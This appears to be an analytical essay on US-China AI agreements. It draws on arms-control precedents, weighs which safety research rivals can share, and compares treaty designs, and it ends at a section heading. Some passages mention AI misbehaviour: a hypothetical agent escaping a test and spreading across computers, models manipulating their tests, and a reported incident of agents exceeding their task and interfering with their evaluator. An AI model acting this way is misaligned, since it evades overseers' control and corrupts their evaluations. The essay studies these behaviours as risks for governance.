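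The pathogen comparison also fits badly before a frontier model is released, when the model is still in a known data centre and a limit or an inspection could do the most good. The missile is a better comparison at that stage.

More seriously, a natural virus threatens every country, while a frontier model is something both the United States and China want. Even so, the two countries spent much of the COVID-19 pandemic blaming each other, and Chinese authorities have never released all the early data that WHO advisers asked for. Their rivalry persisted while the virus was killing people in both countries, so calling AI a pathogen will not keep rivalry out either. Governments have also sometimes treated pathogens as weapons rather than as a health problem, as when Soviet planners intended to put some on missiles.

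James Lewis draws a more sceptical lesson from biology in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), written after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. He thinks calls for an international agreement are premature. An agreement could be a political promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but that would need the presidents of the United States, China and Russia to take an interest. It could instead set numerical thresholds, like the payload and range limits in the agreement that restricts missile exports, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last. Lewis would amend existing nonproliferation agreements first, and suspects that an AI treaty may never be necessary.

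This argument is largely persuasive for AI-designed biological weapons, since the 1972 convention already bans them regardless of who or what designs them. It does not help with an AI system that escapes its developers' control, which no existing weapons treaty covers. Amending the convention would not be easy, since its members have spent four years on a report about strengthening it.

### Agreements with and without verification

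Wasil and colleagues compare five security agreements and conclude that verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international agreement on AI. Besides the biological convention and the two nuclear cases, they examine the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group founded in 1996 whose members coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

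| Agreement | How members check on each other | Main failure in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | International inspectors | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
| START treaties | Mutual inspections, satellites, data exchange | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors, some at short notice | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
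| Wassenaar Arrangement | No inspections; members share export information | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections; members report on themselves | Defectors exposed the Soviet programme |

All five agreements failed somewhere, so inspections do not guarantee compliance, but they affect how soon the other members learn of a violation and what they can prove. Everyone knew within weeks that Russia had stopped admitting inspectors. The chemical inspectorate could document what Syria had done and suspend Syria's rights in 2021, although Russian vetoes protected the country in the Security Council. By contrast, the Soviet biological programme ran for 16 years before a defector gave Western governments a clear picture of it.

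The chemical and biological weapons treaties are the most useful pair to compare, because each bans a whole class of weapon that a civilian industry could help to make. The chemical weapons treaty has a full inspectorate. A member can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the other cannot refuse. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members had declared, including the huge American and Russian ones. But no member has ever used the right to demand an inspection, and the nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 belonged to a family of chemicals that Russia had never declared.

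Five cases cannot settle the matter, particularly because states accept inspections more readily when there is something to count. The biological convention's record is also better than the Soviet case suggests. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. CEPA attributes their limited spread to the weapons themselves, which are unpredictable, hard to use and quite likely to infect the attacker. Both explanations are probably true. A ban without inspections can hold reasonably well when most governments have little interest in the weapon, but it fails to stop a government that wants it.

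The word "any" is therefore too strong. Smallpox vaccination and laboratory containment needed no inspection of rivals, because a government gained nothing by pretending to take part, and the same is true of much AI safety work. A cap on the most capable models would need inspection, because both powers want those models far more than generals wanted anthrax in 1972. Without it, each would assume the other was cheating, as Soviet officials assumed the Americans were.

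## Which safety work can rivals share without helping each other compete?

A government that shares safety knowledge can give its rival something useful even if it admits no inspectors. The United States faced this problem during the Cold War, when it had to decide whether to help other countries keep their nuclear weapons under control.

### Locks for a rival's bombs

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops anyone without its code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s to weapons it kept in Europe. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have PALs too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. They shared the basic idea, and in December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech.

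In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared this kind of technology with some countries and not others. His answer, as Hatz summarises it, is that sharing depended on the technology's complexity and on trust. The early locks were so simple that Americans could explain the principle without revealing anything sensitive about the warhead, and Soviet engineers could then design their own. More complex safety devices are closely tied to the weapon's design, so helping with them requires scientists from both countries to work closely together, and each side risks exposing secrets.

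In the early 1980s, China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request home from a visit to China's nuclear test site, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a strained reading, since China had tested a bomb in 1964 and so already counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought China might have got help with the locks from Russia instead.

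The United States also declined to share PALs with Pakistan. According to a RAND commentary, American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, which could raise the overall danger. The commentary attributes the failure to cooperate with China and Pakistan, despite favourable circumstances, to a lack of earlier contact between experts.

Ding has only a handful of cases, and it is hard to separate the effects of trust and politics in any of them. The United States cooperated with Russia on complex nuclear security in the 1990s. But Russia was short of money and no longer an enemy, and Washington feared that thieves would get Russia's bomb material.

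### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start exchanges with Russia and China. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992. They met as equals, since the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. In Hecker's experience, joint work on basic science built the trust they needed to work on more sensitive subjects, such as securing nuclear material.

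China had carried out only about 45 tests, so it had more to learn. Hecker still wanted to begin with basic science, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear material.

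The limits kept the Americans away from weapons design but also made the programme less attractive to the Chinese scientists Hecker most wanted to reach. A former head of China's weapons academy later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks. AI negotiators may also find that few people on the other side care about the subject that is safest to share.

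Friendly contact also didn't make either side transparent. In October 1994, while Hecker's team was visiting the academy in Sichuan, the academy carried out a nuclear test in the far west of China, which Hecker did not know about at the time.

The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it pointed to the potential value of scientific contacts. The main evidence came from an informant who approached the CIA in 1995, two years before the joint projects began, so those projects cannot have been the source. Chinese scientists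 had, however, been visiting Los Alamos since 1978.

The exchange was harder to restart than to stop. In the mid-2000s the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, so the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme, while China's weapons scientists continued to work with Russia's.

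Civilian cooperation was more successful. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. But according to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since disrupted official contact even on nuclear security. NTI helped host an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026.

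Hecker believes the Chinese visitors were more interested in how Americans built and ran research laboratories than in particular secrets. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Protecting classified documents may therefore not be enough to make cooperation safe, because visitors can learn how a good laboratory works without seeing any. Hecker still thinks the exchanges were right, and points out that China built a modern weapons complex after they ended. He helped create the exchanges, so he is not a neutral judge of them. Cutting contact did not stop China, but that doesn't show how much the earlier contact had helped.

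### Four areas of AI safety research

The most systematic attempt to answer the same question for AI comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider four risks of working with a rival:

- The work may make the most advanced AI systems more capable everywhere.
- It may improve the rival's AI more than one's own.
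- It may expose other secrets. For example, researchers who study how AI could attack a power grid need to know the grid's weak points.
- It may give the partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in software that the two sides write together.

The first two risks are both forms of capability spillover, but they worry different people. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast will worry about any general gain in AI capabilities, while a government in the lead will worry mostly about gains that narrow its lead.

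Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
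| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures and good practices, such as when a developer should test a model or how it should report an incident. Rivals can share this work most safely because the writers mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies often use standard-setting to favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese actors promoting telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforcing those standards on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

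Some evidence suggests that the United States and China already agree on enough to write protocols together. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate agreement on every major type of risk they tracked except privacy, and strong agreement on the need to tell users how AI systems work. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of their main American sources was an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since revoked.

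Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a company used to train it. Confirming a claim does not improve the model. The two sides can also decide beforehand how much to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states flew over each other's territory using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The remaining risks are that researchers will learn too much about the other side's chips or data centres, or build in a flaw that lets their own government fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint work is especially useful here because neither government is likely to trust a checking device that the other designed alone.

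Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it behaves. They don't directly improve the model, but anyone testing for a dangerous ability has to try to draw out the model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. How much a test reveals also depends heavily on its subject. A test for biased answers reveals very little, while a test for skill at cyberattacks may draw on the knowledge of intelligence agencies.

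Infrastructure means shared tools and equipment, from testing software to large groups of computers. It is the least suitable kind of safety work for rivals to share because it has so many uses. A computing centre that two countries build for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although each country would have a better chance of noticing what the other was doing. Simple testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, is much less risky to share.

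These ratings are the researchers' preliminary judgments. The categories are also broad, so the differences within an area can be larger than those between areas. For example, a joint test for biased answers is surely safer than a joint design for a tamper-proof chip, even though evaluations score worse than verification overall. Bucknall and colleagues also did not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, and protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that is new.

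*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has since taken a similar view. It calls research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest", at least where the research does not touch sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, which shows that people who work for competitors can agree on what to study. However, the paper isn't independent support for the ratings, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues for the point about mutual interest, Bucknall contributed to it, and Mindermann helped to write both papers.

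### How safety research turns into capability

RAND is more cautious about technical work and describes several ways in which sharing it can help a rival compete. Some methods serve both safety and capability from the start. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that get higher ratings. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful, and a government could use it to instil party ideology.

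Developers can also use a safety tool for purposes other than safety. For example, a set of hacking problems used to test whether a model is dangerous could help train a model to hack.

Spillover from basic research can take longer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inner workings of models, mainly to check whether they are safe. In a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

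Even a technique that only makes AI more reliable can help a rival compete, because armies and companies are more willing to use a system they can control. RAND compares this to giving someone better seat belts and brakes, which may encourage them to drive faster. American officials had the same worry about locks for Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

These examples explain why RAND prefers to start with nontechnical subjects. The United States could also learn from such talks. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing how to design a reporting system.

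Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols, but their view of verification suggests that RAND has drawn the line in the wrong place. Measuring the compute used in a training run is highly technical, but working out how to do it doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. Some nontechnical talks could reveal more. For instance, officials discussing exactly when a model's hacking skills become alarming might disclose what their own intelligence services can already do. A more useful test would be whether the work shows a rival how to get more out of a model or reveals a secret the rival doesn't already know.

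How much spillover matters also depends on the size of the lead. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but thinks even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress speeds up. Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models, which include most of China's, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A technique that saved a Chinese company two months would close a good part of that gap. But a country has fewer secrets to protect if its rival has nearly caught up.

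### The case against sharing anything

Some American officials and commentators think that nearly any technical cooperation with China speeds up its rise. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* cites civilian nuclear power, saying that China's industry grew in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, including through legal trade. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, makes a similar charge about Energy Department-funded research. Hecker thinks the report sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report". Accusations that Chinese companies had stolen American AI technology also hung over the September 2026 talks, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

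However, information flows both ways. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks would help Washington understand China's advances and weaknesses. Hecker says the laboratory exchange similarly gave Americans a rare view of China's weapons programme until it ended. This is a good argument for persuading American hawks to support such contacts, but it also gives Chinese hawks a reason to avoid them.

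The hawkish argument is strongest against long visits, joint laboratories and shared code, because people who work side by side pick up skills that agreements don't list. Hecker's own account supports this point. The argument is much weaker against a reporting form or a list of definitions, which either government could publish without losing an advantage.

Keeping officials apart would also leave open the busiest channel, academic collaboration. American and Chinese academics write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans. To prevent spillover, a government would have to restrict its own scientists, which would slow its own research too.

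### Incident reports and biological tests

Proposals for a shared format for reporting AI incidents and for shared tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon show how much the details matter.

The incident format is more urgent, because the incident channel of September 2026 will need one. To use the channel well, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and which facts to send.

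A completed form might reveal something about how to build AI, even though a blank one would not. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that an AI agent has escaped from a test and is spreading to other computers. American officials need to know when it got out, whether it is still running, what kinds of systems it can enter and how to recognise it. They don't need to know how the laboratory trained it. A full account of how it escaped would be more dangerous, because it could also serve as instructions for an attack. The first alert could omit that account, and the laboratory could send it separately to the makers of the vulnerable software. The form would set in advance how much each side sees, as the sensor rules did under the Open Skies Treaty.

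The format would do less to prevent deliberate abuse. A government could invent an incident to make its rival shut down useful systems, or report a real one late. But the recipient could check its own networks for signs of trouble before acting, so a false alarm would probably do limited damage.

Biological tests are harder to share. Some consist of questions about laboratory work, and others are uplift studies, which compare how well people complete a task with and without a model's help. Both countries have good reason to want better tests. Casper and colleagues list uplift studies among urgent priorities and report that models already beat experts with doctorates on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse.

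A good test question asks about a step where a real weapon-maker would get stuck, so a full set of questions lists those steps, and the answers explain how to get past them. A developer could also use the questions and answers to train a model in the skills the test is meant to detect. Even the choice of questions might reveal to a rival what a country's biodefence scientists know and fear. American officials, mindful of the secret Soviet programme, would be reluctant to send such a list to any government they suspected of wanting biological weapons. Joint testing might also give each side access to the other's model.

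Rivals could share their methods for testing AI safety while keeping the test questions secret. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which grew out of an unofficial dialogue, recommends that governments share good practices for safety tests, name official technical contacts and exchange information about threats. It also recommends that testers avoid checking a model's predictions in the laboratory if this could create something dangerous, and use safe substitutes where necessary. Governments could do all of this without revealing their test questions. The document's supporters include biosecurity centres at Johns Hopkins and Tianjin universities, and St Petersburg State University in Russia. Their endorsements show that experts in all three countries can support these measures, though not that their governments would.

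Keeping the questions secret makes the tests less convincing, because neither American nor Chinese officials would know whether the other country's laboratories had asked their models hard questions or easy ones. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that can run a test without revealing its contents. In principle, one country could use these to put its secret questions to the other's model. Both countries would have to trust the computers running the test, so they would need to do some of the joint verification research first.

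## How would an AI agreement built on these models work?

Most designs for an AI agreement borrow from nuclear history, though few copy it closely. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups: early control of a new technology, security between rivals, international institutions, and safety rules within countries.

Writers on AI agreements draw on different parts of nuclear history. Some study the years before Hiroshima, when a few physicists tried to keep fission research secret. Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project anyway. He infers that AI developers cannot put off safety work until just before they build something powerful, because their rivals would be close behind. Others borrow the idea of controlling a scarce ingredient, with advanced chips in place of uranium and plutonium. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan modelled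 on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep chips from states that stay outside.

The papers largely agree on where the comparison fails. AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to settle opinion about its danger, software is harder to detect than uranium and easier to copy, private companies lead the work, and AI changes faster than institutions do.

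Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology can be useful even when the match is poor. Theories of deterrence and arms control give researchers a precise vocabulary for rivalry. Failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings, and learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a finding. Because governments once seriously discussed international ownership of atomic energy, researchers can propose equally drastic ideas for AI without seeming absurd.

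The warnings are probably the most valuable of these. The precedent for drastic ideas proves little, since the great powers considered and then rejected them. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the 43 she included lean towards writers who found something to borrow.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA equivalent for superintelligence. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, later also cited the agency as a model, and the critical article in AI Frontiers was a reply to him.

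Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, thinks proposals were easy to criticize in 2023 because nobody had yet worked one out in detail. He answers the three main criticisms in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

The first problem is that governments do not agree on the danger. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. That should help, but two governments can read the same test result and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

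Critics also object that AI is intangible. Belfield agrees that a finished model is, but argues that the process of making one is not. He expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. This answers the objection well for the period before a model's release, but not once anyone can download it.

Most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and spotting violations, according to Belfield, but some critics think it has failed. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, takes a position in between. Inspectors from the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have given governments valuable information. But the IAEA cannot punish a violator, and the OPCW can do little more than suspend or remove a member, so tougher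 penalties depend on the great powers. In 2024, for example, the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

Wasil thinks an AI agreement can still be useful without lasting forever. It has to hold long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems, and he mentions 10, 30 or 50 years as possibilities. This is much easier than making an agreement permanent, although even ten years would be a long time for governments to hold back a technology that changes every few months.

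The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex" of several institutions with overlapping jobs, rather than a single agency. The designs below differ on who sets the rules, what makes a state join and what happens if it leaves, and governments could combine parts of them.

### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield's own plan follows the nuclear model most closely. Each member would pass laws requiring AI developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect models from theft, report large data centres and computing jobs, and share safety test results. These duties would tighten over time, so developers might later need permission instead of only giving notice, and a model's release might depend on its test results. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which Belfield would raise as the technology advances so that it applied to only a few systems.

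An International AI Agency would write common standards and check that members followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the benefits, for example by helping members with skills and computing equipment. Belfield would let it grow slowly out of the cooperation between national AI safety institutes and the regular AI summits. It could begin by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised, then move on to remote checks and finally to inspections of data centres.

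States would join to get access to chips. Under the companion Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record it in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Audits and security features inside the chips would follow. A state that broke the rules would lose its supply until it complied again. Belfield thinks losing supply would hurt, because chips go out of date too quickly for a state to rely on a stockpile for long.

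Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item that the nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip have between one and three. The agreement would need active help only from the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The main objection to the plan is that this concentration would let a few rich chipmakers decide who else may have advanced AI. Belfield expects big buyers without strong AI laws, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent this. He replies that present export controls already restrict chip sales around the world, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way back in.

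The reply is reasonable for the Gulf states but less convincing for China. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. Even if China could join, access to American chips may not tempt a government that wants to stop depending on them. The plan could work well among American allies and customers, but it would leave out the main rival.

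### Certifying governments instead of companies

Many critics of the nuclear model point out that private companies, not governments, build frontier AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) answers this objection more directly than the other proposals do. It models its proposal on civil aviation, shipping and finance, where an international body sets minimum standards, national regulators apply them to companies, and the international body assesses how well each country applies them. In finance, for example, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses countries on 11 outcomes and publishes a "grey" and a "black" list of those with weak controls.

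Their International AI Organization would certify a country if its laws required three kinds of licence:

- **For models.** Anyone planning to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations would first tell the regulator about the training procedure, data and hardware. The regulator would also control access to the finished model.
- **For companies.** A developer would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before.
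- **For data centres.** Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not serve unlicensed developers, and would have to account for every chip they bought.

The compute figure already looks low. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure.

Certified states would refuse to import products that contain AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips to such a country. Punishing a rule-breaker is normally a burden that each government would rather leave to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore require governments to write the trade bans into their own law to be certified, so that punishment would follow by default and stopping it would take political effort. However, fewer governments might agree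 to join at the start, and the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to leave.

Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a company's laboratory, which makes the plan easier to accept for countries with secrets to protect. But the organization would rely heavily on what national regulators told it, and a government that badly wants its own company to win may regulate that company weakly.

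The plan also exempts AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues think military limits are desirable but will take longer. Until those limits exist, a government could move its riskiest project into the exempt category. The US and Chinese governments are the most likely to have such projects.

It is also unclear who would run the organization. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to govern. They want different things from AI regulation, and some might see monitoring as a chance to learn about their rivals' companies. Trager and colleagues therefore leave open whether the organization should belong to the UN, be an independent non-profit, or partner with companies and other private groups.

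### A threshold with a power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues end their review of treaty proposals by proposing their own "conditional AI safety treaty". If a model's training compute exceeded an agreed amount, auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The reviewed proposals offer several reasons to join, including shared technology for members and trade restrictions on outsiders. For two rivals, though, the main attraction would be that the institutes could also pause the other side's development.

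Some of the proposals are much stricter. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a registry of chip owners and quotas on chip production.

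A power to pause depends on tests of whether a system is dangerous, and those tests are still crude. Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, notes that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous either, because a model that can answer hard questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

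The treaty's effect would therefore depend on whether the institutes must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. If the burden falls on the institutes, they will seldom be able to justify a pause, and the country concerned will dispute it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on developers. With today's tests, that could hold up nearly every large model. Some supporters may want that result, but neither government intends it.

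A more common objection is that AI develops faster than states can agree on treaties and put them into effect. The IAEA did not have its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. A compute threshold written into a treaty could be out of date before the last state ratified it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an agreement's compute threshold up to date. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests leaving the numbers out of the final treaty, as the NPT left the details of inspection to separate agreements with the IAEA. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and other researchers want a review every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than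 before. For instance, if a new model matched an older one using half the operations, the threshold might fall by half.

These answers solve the drafting problem better than the political one. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold without going back to the full Parliament, but no comparable body has authority over the United States and China. Each cut in the threshold would bring more companies under the agreement, and a government whose companies had just found the more efficient method would have a strong reason to delay the cut.

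### A club of AI powers

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case in which the major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ban on biological weapons fits this pattern, since Nixon gave them up when the United States already had a nuclear arsenal. The major powers have, however, kept dangerous technologies from others.

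Their "NPT+" would do the same for advanced AI. A few powers would go on competing, deny the technology to everyone else, agree among themselves on norms for using it, and compensate the states they exclude. The compensation might be access to powerful models over the internet, which would let the owner keep the weights and watch for misuse. Here the trigger is the spread of the technology to a new state, regardless of the size of any training run. The powers could enforce the rule through a treaty, an informal group like the Wassenaar Arrangement, or their own export controls. A state that defied it would lose access to chips and, under a treaty, might also lose its compensation.

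An AI agreement built on these models would need less checking than the other designs, because Washington and Beijing would not have to open their data centres to each other. It would also be easier for them to accept because it would let them keep their lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such a club to weaken over time. Excluded states will push against it, as will companies that want to sell to them, and the powers will be tempted to overlook violations by their friends. The pressure also grows as the danger seems to fade, as it did after the Cold War, when Western countries replaced their strict export committee, CoCom, with the much looser Wassenaar group.

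An AI agreement would start from unequal access to computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that researchers found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, just 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of large AI computing clusters, and China had about 15%.

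Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open-weight models are one of the few ways poorer countries can have AI they control. Access over the internet would leave them dependent on a foreign company. Gomes also thinks tight restrictions would drive users to smuggled chips and unsupervised copies. Gomes instead proposes keeping models widely available, building safeguards into the chips that run them, and setting up an international institution with a role like the IAEA's. This is fairer than a club, but it would take years to work because people can already run capable models on older hardware without these safeguards.

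Fairness aside, NPT+ hardly limits what the two leading powers build, so it offers little to someone who mainly fears an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory. It could also miss dangerous uses of smaller systems that don't need a frontier data centre. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to look for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, some of them possibly far deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

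For this reason they also consider an alternative to the club, modeled on the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal of 1946, in which a single international organization would control the most advanced AI. Such a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a cap on every country but would take more power away from governments. They think it is too early to say which option is most feasible.

### Agreeing on when to brake

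The newest of the main designs leaves the pace of AI alone until something goes wrong. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, published in Fortune in September, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before they reached it. Her list of possible signs includes:

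- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- development methods that leave people much less able to see what the systems are doing

Some of these ideas had already appeared in 2024, when Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called for early-warning thresholds and for developers to show their own governments that they would not cross agreed red lines. Shlomit Wagman brings experience from finance, where she chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She does not expect the United States and China to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, and would leave all three out.

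Wagman (2026) set out her ideas about institutions in an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. She calls the nuclear comparison wrong because governments ran nuclear programmes at sites that others could identify, while private companies develop AI on commercial equipment all over the world. She sees banks as a closer comparison because they compete across borders and share risks that no single bank can contain. FATF changed banks' behaviour without waiting decades for a treaty, and more than 120 countries have adopted its rules on cryptocurrency. For AI, Wagman wants panels of experts from governments and companies to judge results instead of prescribing technical methods. Countries and companies that met the criteria would get market access and cooperation, and the rest would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the US and China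 is essential, but only a wider group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

The finance model is good at influencing small and medium-sized countries, which need their banking links, but it has done less well with great powers. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on its black list despite Ukraine's repeated requests. An AI body with the same methods would probably find it easier to discipline a small country like Malta than a great power like China.

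Private developers are a problem here too, because most of the warning signs would appear first inside a company. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a company's research its own models do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside the companies. Wagman likes the idea but points out that a rival government still would not know what is happening there.

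Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as normal. Wagman cites the incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. That looks much like one of her warning signs. If the two governments set the trigger below today's level of such behaviour, they would have to brake on the day they signed, but a higher trigger would mean accepting behaviour that already worries them.

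### One model under two agreements

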